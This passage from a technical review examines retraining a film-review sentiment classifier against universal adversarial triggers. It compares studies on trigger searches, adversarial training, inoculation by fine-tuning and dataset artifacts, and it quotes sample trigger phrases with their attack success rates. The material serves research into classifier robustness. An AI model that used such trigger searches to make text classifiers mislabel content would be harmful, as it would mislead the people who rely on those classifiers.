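Their remark about β concerns the upward trend over the 20 rounds, though, and a curve can rise more steeply overall and still end on a bad round. They also mention "significant fluctuation from iteration to iteration". If the scores vary that much, a table of single values is weak evidence for any setting. The long runs don't support a high β either, since values of 0.6 and 1.0 both ended with 141 of the 428 attacked reviews classified correctly when the original reviews were kept.

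The rows for five and ten epochs at a β of 0.6 are identical to four decimal places in both columns. Perhaps training stopped early in both runs and the same random seeds led to the same model. The match could also be a copying error.

More rounds seem to help. At a β of 0.6 with five epochs, attacked accuracy rose by about 20 points in the first 20 rounds and was another 10 points higher after 100. This assumes that the short run kept the original reviews, which the paper does not specify. Progress was slow after the first 20 rounds, and it's unclear how much higher accuracy would have gone with more rounds.

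### Why it might have worked

Arockiaraj and colleagues were surprised that the run without the original reviews did best. They suggest that the triggers make the training data more diverse, which improves both accuracy and robustness, and they take this as a sign that the weakness came from the dataset.

Diversity may well help in general, but it doesn't explain why that run beat the others, because the run used the less varied of the two kinds of training set. With a β of 1.0, both kinds contain a triggered copy of every review, and the more varied kind also contains all the clean reviews.

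A simpler difference is the proportion of training texts that begin with a trigger. It was about 38% when the originals were kept and β was 0.6, 50% when they were kept and β was 1.0, and 100% when they were removed. One would normally expect retraining only on attacked reviews to lower clean accuracy, and it may have done so on positive reviews.

It is also possible that the classifier learned to discount the opening words, because every trigger in training stood at the beginning. Giving those words less weight does no harm when all the training texts start with three irrelevant words, but it discards real content when half of the texts are ordinary reviews. This explanation also predicts that the run without the originals would do best.

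There is a precedent in question answering. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, retrained a model on paragraphs with a misleading sentence added to the end. Its score on such paragraphs, measured by overlap with the correct answer, rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they put the sentence at the start and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, barely above the original model's 34.3. They concluded that it had probably only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, got much better results by inserting the sentences at random places and varying the false answers. The greater diversity helped, but it included diversity of position, which the film-review experiment lacked.

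The film-review classifier cannot have learned to ignore the first three words completely. If it had, a trigger there would have had no effect, and its accuracy under attack would have been close to its clean accuracy. It was 35 points lower, so at most the classifier learned to give those words less weight.

Or the attacker may have been running out of strong words, as in the toy example. If each round produced one three-word trigger, 100 rounds would have covered at most 300 different words. These would be under 2% of the roughly 17,000-word SST vocabulary used in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021), but they might include many of the strongest, because only a small minority of words can flip a review's classification. Attacked accuracy would then rise quickly at first and more slowly later, which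 is roughly what happened.

As in the toy example, this kind of protection would cause some mistakes on unattacked reviews. One trigger from the attack experiments was "vividly thought-provoking captivating". If the retraining triggers were similar, the classifier learned to give less weight to praise, and the extra mistakes would fall on positive reviews, where nobody counted them. Negative reviews might even be classified more accurately. The retrained classifier, unlike the original, was right about an attacked review that begins "a great ensemble cast can't lift this heartfelt enterprise". This is consistent with the explanation, but Arockiaraj and colleagues print only three such examples and saw no specific pattern in the errors.

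Moving a fresh trigger to the end of the review would help distinguish between the last two explanations. A classifier that only gives the opening less weight should then do badly, while one that has stopped relying on the attacker's best words should do about as well as before.

### What the experiment left out

Arockiaraj and colleagues did not vary position or several other things, and some of these omissions make the 48.8% less certain. With only 428 reviews, the choice of reviews alone gives that figure a margin of about five points either way. Differences between training runs add an unknown amount to this, because each row of the main table comes from a single run with one set of random seeds. The 16-point advantage of training without the originals is too large to be due to the choice of reviews, but it could shrink with another seed. The changes in clean accuracy amount to between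 6 and 19 reviews and could easily be chance.

They also compared their settings on the development set and reported the best result on the same reviews, with no scores for the separate test set. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate how well the chosen setting performs, probably by a few points here. Repeating the best run with five seeds and scoring the results on the test set would have taken about ten hours of computing.

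Other omissions limit how far the result applies. Their attack experiments used three-word triggers, and they mention no other length for the retraining. A longer trigger would probably push the retrained classifier's accuracy below 48.8%, since longer triggers did more damage in the tests of Wallace and colleagues. The 2026 study tried no other search method against the retrained classifier, and it reports no attack in the opposite direction, with triggers that make positive reviews look negative. The missing reverse attack matters most if retraining did make the classifier more likely to answer "negative", because triggers like "sucks lifeless lifeless" could then fool it more easily.

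The choice of network may matter just as much. Li and colleagues ran the Wallace search, with sentiment words excluded, on several small classifiers trained on SST, trying to make them label positive reviews as negative. The attack succeeded on 53% of reviews with an LSTM that learned its own embeddings and on 85% with an LSTM that used ready-made FastText embeddings. It succeeded on every review with a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, but on only 16% with a small self-attention network on top of BERT embeddings. They did no retraining, but the BERT-based classifier had far less accuracy to regain than one whose accuracy falls to 3%.

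### A similar loop for pairs of sentences

The closest experiment on another task succeeded much more fully. *Training NLI Models Through Universal Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

The attack replaces the hypothesis with one fixed string that the model classifies as entailed by almost any premise. One large transformer classified "a exceeds lowly herein1974" as entailed by every premise in the evaluation data. A variant of the Wallace search generated 500 five-word strings for each model. On average, the models classified a string as entailed by more than 79% of premises.

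For the defence, Lin and colleagues paused training at 40 evenly spaced points, searched for new strings of five to seven words, and kept those that fooled the current model on more than a third of premises. In 30% of the training steps, they added examples that paired premises with these strings, labelled "neutral". When they repeated the search on the finished BERT models, the average success rate was below 5%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. For the smaller BERT model, it fell from 89.6% to 89.2% on one dataset and from 84.0% to 83.6% on the other.

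The defence looks less complete when measured by the best string, which an attacker would use, rather than an average one. The best strings against the retrained models still worked on 27% to 39% of premises, compared with 98% or more for the best strings against the same models without the defence. This large improvement extended beyond the training conditions. The retrained models were more robust at every length tested, up to 23 words. They also did better against ordinary grammatical sentences that had fooled the original models, so they had learned more than to answer "neutral" to gibberish. On one dataset, the success rate of those sentences fell by an average of 31% for the smaller BERT model and 21% for the larger one.

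These results show that repeated searching and retraining can give a text classifier considerable protection against new universal attacks, but not that a sentiment classifier would gain the same protection. When a nonsense string replaces the hypothesis, the correct answer is always "neutral", so the model can learn to connect such strings with that one label. A film review with a trigger in front of it keeps its original label, which may be positive or negative, so the classifier has to determine the label from the rest of the text.

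Lin and colleagues deliberately replaced the hypothesis because they expected a model trained on added strings to learn to ignore the place where the strings appear, as the question-answering model seems to have done. Arockiaraj and colleagues trained on strings added in one fixed place and reported no tests with strings in other places.

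## Triggers that are themselves opinions

Every attacked score so far rests on the assumption that a review keeps its correct label when a phrase is added in front of it. This clearly holds for "zoning tapping fiennes", which expresses no opinion. But Arockiaraj and colleagues also found triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "vividly thought-provoking captivating" for negative ones. Some readers would probably label a text negative if it called a film disgusting garbage and then praised it. If they are right, a classifier that labels the text negative is correct, and retraining it to answer "positive" would train it to give the wrong answer.

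### Lists of forbidden words

As a precaution, researchers usually exclude opinion words from the search using a sentiment lexicon, a list of words that normally express a favourable or unfavourable opinion. Wallace and colleagues used the same list as Song and colleagues, who explain that a sentiment word in the trigger could directly change the sentiment of the review.

The list fails to exclude many triggers that are opinions. When Song and colleagues ran the Wallace search with the list in place, it returned "vividly riveting soar" for negative reviews and an eight-word trigger that begins "sunny vitality blessed", both of which are plainly praise. *MINIMAL* also describes removing the words on this list, yet it reports that "worthless endurance useless" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. Any list of negative words should include "worthless" and "useless", so the filter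 in that experiment may not have worked as described. A list of single words also can't catch an opinion made of neutral words, such as "we left early".

Still, "zoning tapping fiennes" and "combined energy efficiency" also passed the filter, and they lowered accuracy a lot without expressing any opinion. Classifiers therefore have a weakness that does not depend on opinion words. It is hard to tell how much of this weakness a given experiment has measured.

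### What plain opinion words do

Arockiaraj and colleagues do not mention a lexicon, and nearly all the triggers they print for film reviews are opinions. They also tried much simpler phrases for comparison. The table shows the share of reviews the classifier still labelled correctly with each phrase at the start.

| How they chose the phrase | Positive reviews (91.0% with no phrase) | Negative reviews (89.3% with no phrase) |
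|---|---|---|
| By hand | "bad bad bad": 37.8% | "positive positive": 47.2% |
| Frequent words from reviews with the opposite label | "bad, much, characters": 38.1% | "good, funny, comedy": 44.2% |
| Best of many random phrases | "pointless sooooo lifeless": 11.3% | "captivates unforgettable sensual": 20.3% |
| Gradient search | "sucks lifeless lifeless": 8.6% | "vividly thought-provoking captivating": 9.3% |

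The phrases in the first row came from at most two options each, so there was hardly any search. Even so, "bad bad bad" did about 65% as much damage as the best trigger from the gradient search, and "positive positive" did about 53% as much. A classifier that has learned that "bad" is a negative word will lean towards "negative" when the word appears three times. Part of the measured damage therefore comes from the classifier responding to sentiment words, as it was built to do.

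That doesn't make 65% of the errors correct answers. Many people would still label a glowing review positive if it began with "bad bad bad", so the classifier probably gives those three words too much weight. But giving too much weight to words that express an opinion is a fault of degree, quite different from that of a classifier that labels a review negative because of the word "zoning".

Even the random search produced strings of opinions. If the vocabulary is unrestricted, the most effective words against a sentiment classifier are mostly sentiment words, so a retraining loop without a lexicon will tend to train on them.

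### Filtering by meaning

Another way to deal with the problem is to check whole texts, as Le, Park and Lee (2020) did in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* before presenting their own defence. They attacked a convolutional network with two-word triggers on SST and on a similar collection of film reviews. Its accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 2.8%, depending on the dataset and the label. They then compared each attacked review with its original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. They removed the attacked reviews that differed too much from their originals, using the same threshold as for two attacks that alter individual words. Accuracy was then 28% to 30%.

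Le and colleagues do not explain how they counted the removed reviews. They most likely treated them as failed attacks. In that case, the filter rejected about 28% of the texts, and nearly three quarters passed its check on meaning and still fooled the network. If they had instead left the removed reviews out of the count, the filter would have had to reject more than 90% of the texts to produce the same figures.

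The encoder measures general similarity rather than sentiment, so this doesn't settle the matter. SST reviews average 19 words, so adding two words leaves most of the text as it was, whether they are "zoning tapping" or "utter garbage". One example from Le and colleagues puts "charming" in front of "this movie is such a waste!" Most people would take that as sarcasm and keep the negative label. The same word in front of a mildly critical review might change the label, and a general similarity score could easily miss the difference. The filter result is therefore good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on wrecking the text, but weaker evidence that the surviving reviews kept their labels.

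In a study of fact checking, *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) went further by making meaning part of the search for triggers. They attacked a model that decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Their triggers were single words, and eight of the 18 strongest were negations such as "nobody" and "neither". Putting "none" before a claim that the evidence supports produces a claim that the evidence refutes, so the model is right to change its answer.

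They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model. On supported claims, the ordinary triggers lowered it from 0.938 to an average of 0.060. The researchers then repeated the search with a second goal, that another model should rate the altered claim as close in meaning to the original. Only one of the 18 strongest triggers was now a negation, and the score fell only to 0.702. This drop was about three quarters smaller than with the ordinary triggers. Across all the pairs of labels they tested, the drop was about 60% smaller.

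These shares probably overstate how much of the damage came from changed meanings, since any extra requirement makes a search less effective. They also can't be applied reliably to film reviews, because "none" can reverse a claim, while "disgusting garbage" adds an opposing opinion and leaves the original praise in place. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a sentiment classifier, though this would only require searching for triggers with and without a penalty for changing the sentiment.

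### How readers label attacked reviews

The direct way to find the correct label is to ask people, but no published study appears to have done this for reviews that begin with universal triggers. Song and colleagues asked their raters whether the texts seemed natural, not whether they were positive or negative.

In the closest study, *T3*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) put a new sentence in front of Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. They made a separate sentence for each review by altering an ordinary sentence until the classifier gave the wrong rating. For example, "I had an emergency situation" became "I had an appalled situation". They then asked crowdworkers to judge the sentiment of 100 reviews with and without the added sentence, and took the majority answer for each.

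The readers' accuracy fell from 95% to 82%. A BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 70% on unaltered reviews to 36% with the more grammatical sentences and 0.7% with the less grammatical ones. The comparison is loose because the classifier had to predict one of five star ratings, and the readers probably had an easier task. Even so, changed labels cannot explain most of the classifier's drop in accuracy.

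The readers' 13-point drop is harder to dismiss than Wang and colleagues suggest. They attribute it to the extra length and to noise in the voting, but they checked the effect of tied votes only on a question-answering task. With 100 reviews, a drop this large is unlikely to come from the choice of reviews alone. The share of changed labels could well be higher for opinion triggers on SST, where each review is a single sentence and the added words are nothing but praise or abuse.

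If even 13% of the attacked negative reviews had become positive to readers, the best retrained classifier's 48.8% accuracy could correspond to a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to 62%. It would be 36% if the classifier had labelled all of those reviews negative, and 62% if it had labelled them all positive.

There is more evidence on attacks that alter words inside the review, but it conflicts. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, had five people rate each of several thousand attacked texts, and only 50.7% of the SST reviews kept their original label. In one case the attack had replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", so the classifier's new answer was correct. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that more than 80% of successful word-swapping attacks by algorithms on film reviews kept the sentiment.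 Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since Asthana and colleagues counted a median rating at the midpoint of the scale as a lost label, while the other study sorted every text into positive or negative.

Neither figure applies to triggers, because an added phrase can't delete the original opinion the way a word swap can. The studies do show that researchers shouldn't assume the original label is still correct. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, collected examples from 14 attack methods and found that around 90% either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. They kept an example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on the original label, a rule that would work just as well for reviews with triggers.

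### Which label to train on

Retraining with the original label is right when someone other than the reviewer added the phrase. If a competitor pastes "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of a hundred favourable reviews, the customers' opinions haven't changed, so a shop that wants to know what its customers think needs the original labels. The original label is also right for any neutral trigger, whoever wrote it.

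It is wrong when a reader would take the phrase as part of the review. Reviewers often open with their verdict, and a classifier receives only the text, which doesn't show who wrote which words. If it has learned to ignore strong opening words, it will ignore them in honest reviews too. As with the toy classifier, the errors would occur in reviews that depend on one strong word, such as "a captivating film with a slow start".

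The danger is greatest when the classifier no longer trains on clean reviews, because its training data then has no examples of reviews that open with a sincere opinion. Arockiaraj and colleagues got their best accuracy on attacked reviews in that setting.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, describe the same trade-off in general terms. They call an attack fickle if it changes the classifier's answer but not the true label, and obstinate if it changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. They found that standard adversarial training against fickle attacks may make a model more vulnerable to obstinate ones, and they propose training against both at once. Their experiments show that robustness training can make a text model too insensitive, but they covered only natural language inference and paraphrase detection, so they don't measure how often this happens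 with sentiment.

Retraining could also teach a sentiment classifier something useful. Arockiaraj and colleagues found that several of the positive reviews that "irredeemably disgusting garbage" had failed to flip begin with criticism and end with praise. One starts "hardly a masterpiece, but it introduces viewers to". They suspect that the classifier had learned to give more weight to what follows a "but" or a "still". If retraining strengthened that tendency, the classifier could resist a hostile opening and still read ordinary reviews well. An overall score on attacked reviews can't show whether the classifier has learned this or just ignores opening words.

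### A test that would separate the cases

Two measurements would be enough. One is the classifier's accuracy under attack, counting only reviews whose label stays the same when the trigger is added. To identify these, readers would label each review with an opinion trigger in front, with a neutral phrase of the same length in front, and with nothing added. The neutral phrase would separate the effect of the opinion from that of the extra words, which Wang, Pei and colleagues could not do.

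The other measurement is accuracy on texts where the opening opinion should count. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) offers a starting point. It tests commercial sentiment services by adding clearly positive or negative phrases to tweets about airlines and checking whether the sentiment score moves in the wrong direction. When the added phrase was negative, Google's service wrongly raised the score in 34.6% of cases. But a classifier that ignored the added phrase would pass this test, so a version for retrained classifiers should require the score to move in the right direction.

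SST already contains most of the material needed to test this. Its neutral sentences, which the two-label version leaves out, express no opinion that could offset the phrase, so putting "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of one should make it negative. People have also rated the short phrases inside each sentence, so strong opinions can be tested on their own without new labels. If the retrained classifier did worse than the original on these texts, some of its resistance to triggers would come from ignoring real opinions.

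Retraining a second classifier on triggers that people had checked for neutrality would show whether the opinions in the original triggers caused the loss of accuracy. If only the first classifier lost accuracy on these texts, the cause would be its training phrases rather than retraining itself.

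## Whether the weakness lies in the data or in the model

Arockiaraj and colleagues conclude from their retraining results that the classifier's weakness came from "a dataset problem rather than a model problem". If they are right, a developer should be able to fix the classifier by training it on better reviews. A weakness in the network itself would require a different kind of network, because better reviews would only partly help.

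The conclusion that the weakness lies in the data rests on the run that trained only on reviews with triggers, which did best. But every triggered copy contains a whole SST review, so the training data differed from SST only in the few words at the start of each text. The result shows that adding those words helped, but not that the reviews themselves were faulty.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

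The idea of diagnosing a weakness by retraining comes from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019), which Arockiaraj and colleagues cite. Researchers often build challenge sets, which are test sets altered so that models fail on them but people can still cope. Researchers can't tell from a low score alone why a model failed, so the paper proposed retraining the model on a small number of the altered texts and observing how its performance changes.

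They first train a model on the original data and measure the gap between its accuracy on the original test set and its accuracy on the challenge set. They then continue training on up to 1,000 challenge examples, stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five epochs, and measure both accuracies again.

If the gap closes and the original accuracy holds, Liu and colleagues blame the training data, which probably lacked variety that the model could easily have learned from. If neither score changes, they blame the model, because it could not adapt even after some exposure to the challenge texts. If the gap closes but accuracy on the original texts falls, the model has shifted towards challenge texts that conflict with the originals, perhaps because the two sets have different proportions of labels or because certain words predict the label in only one of them.

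"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" (Liu et al., 2019) tested whether fine-tuning a model on a small number of challenge examples corrects its errors, using five challenge sets for natural language inference and the misleading sentences Jia and Liang built for question answering.

| Challenge set | Change to the text | Gap after fine-tuning | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Almost closed | Held |
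| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Almost closed | Held |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Hardly changed | Held |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Hardly changed | Held |
| Numerical reasoning | New sentence pairs about quantities | Closed | Fell substantially |
| Question answering | Misleading sentence added at the end | About 60% closed | Fell by 7% |

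On the first two sets, ESIM, an LSTM-based network, needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap. Those two sets are very similar to universal triggers, since each adds one fixed phrase to every hypothesis. But Liu and colleagues tested the network on the same phrase they had trained it on, so the trigger was already seen. The quick recovery shows that the original data lacked examples that would train the network to ignore "and true is true". It is only weak evidence of how the network would handle a new phrase.

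The length-mismatch result is odd in this light, because that set puts the same phrase in the premise instead of the hypothesis. It is hard to believe that a network that can learn to ignore the phrase in a hypothesis is inherently unable to ignore it in a premise. ESIM's gap on this set was only 2.5 points before fine-tuning, so there may have been little to correct. An unchanged score therefore does not always mean the model is weak.

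A network can also close the gap without learning the skill being tested. Both networks closed the gap on numerical reasoning, one of them with only 100 examples, very few for learning arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules answer 82% of that dataset correctly without any arithmetic. For example, when the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", the answer is "neutral" 95% of the time. The networks had probably learned rules like these.

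Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, built a larger set of questions about quantities to check what such a recovery means. A BERT model scored 39.8% on it before fine-tuning and was nearly perfect after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, which under the inoculation method suggests that the weakness lies in the data. They then trained the model on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples. They concluded that the model had mostly memorised pairs of numbers and that the weakness was in the model.

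Even that conclusion is uncertain, because a narrow range of numbers is itself a limitation of the training data. Variety also mattered in another of their tests, which taught the model that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". The model needed training on complex sentences to reach good accuracy on them, though it had little trouble with new verbs. A model that fails after retraining may therefore have needed different examples.

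*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the third pattern again with a stronger model, RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 300 altered examples of a task that checks statements against tables raised its accuracy on the altered examples but lowered it on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses the related concern that a fine-tuned question-answering model may only have learned quirks of the challenge set.

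### The SST results under this scheme

The best SST run falls between two of these patterns. It regained 58% of the lost accuracy with no apparent loss on clean negative reviews, so under this scheme the weakness would lie partly in the data and possibly also in the network. The two runs that kept the original reviews regained 38% and lost about four points of clean accuracy, which is closer to the third pattern. The diagnosis of the original classifier therefore depends on a setting chosen for the repair, which it should not.

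Liu and colleagues also designed their method to use few examples. The 100 examples that were enough for ESIM made up less than 0.03% of its original training data, and the same share of SST would be about two reviews. Arockiaraj and colleagues put triggers on most or all of the training reviews and continued for 100 rounds. If slow learning is a sign of a weak model, their classifier looks weak. But their test was harder, because the classifier almost certainly faced new triggers each time, so a partial recovery is weaker evidence against the model than it would be on a fixed challenge set.

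The missing scores on clean positive reviews are a more serious problem, because the scheme depends on whether accuracy held on all the original data. Liu and colleagues likewise consider a result uninformative when nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, since the model may only have learned to give that label.

### Rewrite rules that keep the meaning

Another earlier experiment retrained a film-review classifier using rewrite rules instead of triggers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for simple replacements, such as "film" for "movie", that flip the classifier's label without changing the review's meaning. Like a trigger, one rule works on many reviews, but only on those that contain the words it replaces.

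The search treats the classifier as a black box. It begins by paraphrasing sentences that the classifier labels correctly, using translation models that turn each sentence into French or Portuguese and back into English. Each paraphrase $x'$ of a sentence $x$ gets a score for how well it keeps the meaning:

$$S(x,x')=\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $P(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that the round trip produces $x'$, and $P(x\mid x)$ is the probability that it returns the original. Nie (2019), in a reading-group post with the same title as the paper, explains why the division is necessary. When a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is spread over all of them, so each one has a low probability. The probability of the original is also low then, so dividing by it makes the scores of different sentences comparable.

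When a paraphrase scores high enough and flips the label, the method extracts the smallest change that turns the original into the paraphrase and proposes it as a rule. It also proposes versions that include a neighbouring word or replace a specific word with its word class. It then discards rules that fail to keep the meaning at least 90% of the time. From the remainder, it selects a set $R$ of at most $B$ rules that comes close to maximising

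$$\sum_{x}\ \max_{r\in R}\ S(x,r(x))\,A(x,r(x))$$

where $r(x)$ is the sentence after rule $r$, and $A$ is 1 if the rule flips the label and keeps the meaning, and 0 otherwise. Each sentence counts only once, under the rule that works best on it, so a second rule that flips the same sentences adds nothing. Finding the best possible set would take too long. The method instead adds the most useful remaining rule at each step, which guarantees at least 63% of the maximum.

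Ribeiro and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that averages the embeddings of a text's words and word pairs, to classify sentiment in Rotten Tomatoes reviews. They tested it on single sentences from IMDb reviews. Changing "is" to "was" flipped 4% of its correct labels, and changing "movie" to "film" flipped 2%. Nie's reading group pointed out that these percentages don't show how often each replacement applies. If one sentence in ten contained "movie", a 2% flip rate would mean that the replacement flipped the labels of a fifth of the sentences it changed.

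Twenty-six people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing then checked the rules, and 16 sentiment rules each got approval from at least 20 of them. This check largely avoids the doubt about labels that triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" raise. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the 16 rules to the training reviews, added the altered copies to the originals, and retrained the classifier.

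| | Error on unaltered sentences | Error on rule-altered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 22.1% | 12.6% |
| After retraining | 21.3% | 3.4% |

The second column covers only sentences that the classifier labelled correctly before the rules changed them. Retraining removed nearly three quarters of the errors on these sentences, and the change in the first column is no larger than a different random seed could produce. Under the inoculation scheme, this result suggests that the weakness lies in the data.

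A flaw in the data could also plausibly explain the weakness. If "movie" appears more often than "film" in negative training reviews, fastText will treat it as slightly negative. Adding the altered copies evens out the counts, because many "movie" reviews gain a copy that says "film" and has the same label, and vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a visual question-answering model, where they could identify the gaps in the data more directly. The model was fragile on questions beginning with "Which" because its training data had none, and its trouble with the spelling "colour" probably came from American data.

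But fastText contributed to the problem too. Because it averages embeddings, "movie" shifts the score in the same direction in every review, regardless of context. Another classifier might have learned from the same reviews that the word doesn't affect sentiment. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the retrained classifier on the same 16 rules they had used to retrain it and did not search for new ones, so the 3.4% is equivalent to a score on seen triggers.

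### Different networks on the same reviews

Keeping the data fixed and changing the model separates the two causes more directly. Li and colleagues did this in their 2021 study, although they presented it as a comparison of weaknesses and tried no defence. They trained three kinds of network on SST, Yelp reviews and AG-News, which contains news articles sorted by topic. Each network either learned its own embeddings or used fixed ones from GloVe, FastText or BERT. GloVe and FastText give a word the same numbers in every sentence, while BERT adjusts them to the context.

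The table shows how often the Wallace search pushed texts towards the chosen label, "negative" for reviews and "business" for news.

| Dataset and network | Own embeddings | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, LSTM | 53% | 43% | 85% | 43% |
| SST, convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| SST, self-attention | 43% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 55% | 81% | 58% | 16% |
| Yelp, convolutional | 100% | 91% | 100% | 24% |
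| Yelp, self-attention | 15% | 97% | 98% | 10% |
| AG-News, LSTM | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| AG-News, convolutional | 100% | 88% | 100% | 4% |
| AG-News, self-attention | 2% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that LSTMs and convolutional networks are more vulnerable than self-attention networks. This conclusion holds on all three datasets when the networks learn their own embeddings, though the LSTM's disadvantage on SST is only ten points. With GloVe or FastText embeddings, it no longer holds for sentiment, as the self-attention network does worse than the LSTM on both review datasets.

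These results suggest that the weakness comes at least partly from the model. All twelve SST classifiers were trained on the same reviews, but attack success ranged from 16% to 100%. Some of that variation comes from the networks and some from the embeddings, which bring in patterns from text outside SST. Triggers found on an LSTM with FastText embeddings were at least 70% as effective as each network's own triggers on the GloVe networks, but at most 12% as effective on the BERT networks.

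The small size of SST does not explain the weakness well either. Arockiaraj and colleagues suggest that it may have led their model to overfit on random features, which would account for some of the fluctuation in their scores. Yelp is a far larger collection, with about 43 times as many different words as SST. The comparison is imperfect because restaurant reviews differ from film reviews in length and vocabulary, but the LSTM with its own embeddings and the convolutional network were just as vulnerable on Yelp. Only the self-attention network was much less vulnerable there.

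Li and colleagues suspect that the weakness may be inherent in the models. They reran the search with a single example text instead of batches of data, and on SST it found 16 of the same 21 trigger words.

### Words that go with a label

The best evidence for a fault in the data comes from dataset artifacts, patterns that predict the label in one dataset but would not do so in general. A common measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

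$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the word $w$ appears with the label $y$ to how often it would if the two were unrelated. If half the texts are negative and a word appears only in negative ones, its PMI with "negative" is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of zero.

Wallace and colleagues applied this measure to natural language inference, not to sentiment. They ranked every word in the hypotheses of SNLI, a large inference dataset, by its PMI with each label. All ten trigger words they list for "contradiction" were above the 97th percentile, and "nobody" ranked first. They also did the reverse, using words that rank high for contradiction as triggers. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to the hypothesis cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to below 4%.

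An attacker could find those words by counting, without running the model, so the data must play a large part in this weakness. The pattern was weaker for "entailment", where only five of the ten listed words were above the 95th percentile. Triggers aimed at that label also mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase that overlap.

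In question answering, word counts explained much less. "Because" was the word most typical of the text before answers to "why" questions, and it appeared in the trigger for those questions. But other words in the trigger never appeared near such answers, and triggers made from high-PMI words worked only slightly better than the target answer alone. Wallace and colleagues attribute the success of triggers to failures of both the model and the data.

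The evidence is thinner for sentiment. Li and colleagues took the five words with the highest PMI in SST and used each as a trigger. The words succeeded on 10% to 20% of reviews with the LSTM, on 10% to 50% with the convolutional network, and on none with the self-attention network. They take this as a sign that self-attention relies less on artifacts. If so, artifacts cannot explain why the gradient search still succeeded on 43% of reviews with that network. The comparison is rough, because the search used phrases of up to three words rather than single words.

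PMI is also a poor way to choose strong triggers. A word that occurs once has the same PMI as one that occurs a hundred times, always with the same label, so many rare words rank near the top. On Yelp, "Horrible" had the target label in 4,136 of its 4,158 occurrences but ranked 311,571st. The top five words in SST may have been so rare that the networks had learned little about them.

Li and colleagues also report that the self-attention network's SST triggers used words with low PMI, but their counts for these words are puzzling. They name "negative" as the target label for this experiment and list "mess" as appearing with it in only 1 of 30 cases. It is unlikely that the other 29 uses were in positive film reviews. If the count refers to positive reviews instead, "mess" is strongly tied to the target label and supports the opposite conclusion.

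In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked a BERT-type classifier that flags unfair clauses in terms of service. An eight-token trigger from the gradient search cut its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. Eight words with high PMI for "fair" lowered accuracy only to about 76%, but a version of PMI that gives more weight to frequent words lowered it to about 60%. Word counts could therefore reproduce about a third of the loss in accuracy, and the gradient search found the rest by using the model.

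In sentiment classification, even a strong correlation between a word and a label need not be an artifact. "Lifeless" goes with negative reviews because it is a criticism, so the classifier has learned its meaning correctly from SST, and any fault lies in how much weight the classifier gives it. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is a better candidate for a fault in the data, because its words are rare and a chance association with one label could easily have shaped what the classifier learned about them.

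### What a gain from retraining can show

If the same network becomes more accurate on fresh triggers after training on other texts, it was capable of doing better under attack. For the SST classifier, this holds up to the 48.8% it reached. The result doesn't show whether the network could have improved further, because the remaining errors could come from its design, from too few rounds, or from triggers that were too similar.

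Recovery after retraining does not show that the fault lies in the data. In tests on SST by Li and colleagues, attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a convolutional network with GloVe embeddings, but only 16% of the time against a self-attention network with BERT embeddings. By the reasoning of Arockiaraj and colleagues, this improvement would prove that the fault lay in the model. Changing the data and changing the model both help, but neither result shows that the other part was sound. A weakness that arises from a particular network learning from particular reviews can disappear when either one changes. The same reasoning would also blame the data for the toy classifier's weakness because it recovered fully on its first trigger, even though its simple design was part of the cause.

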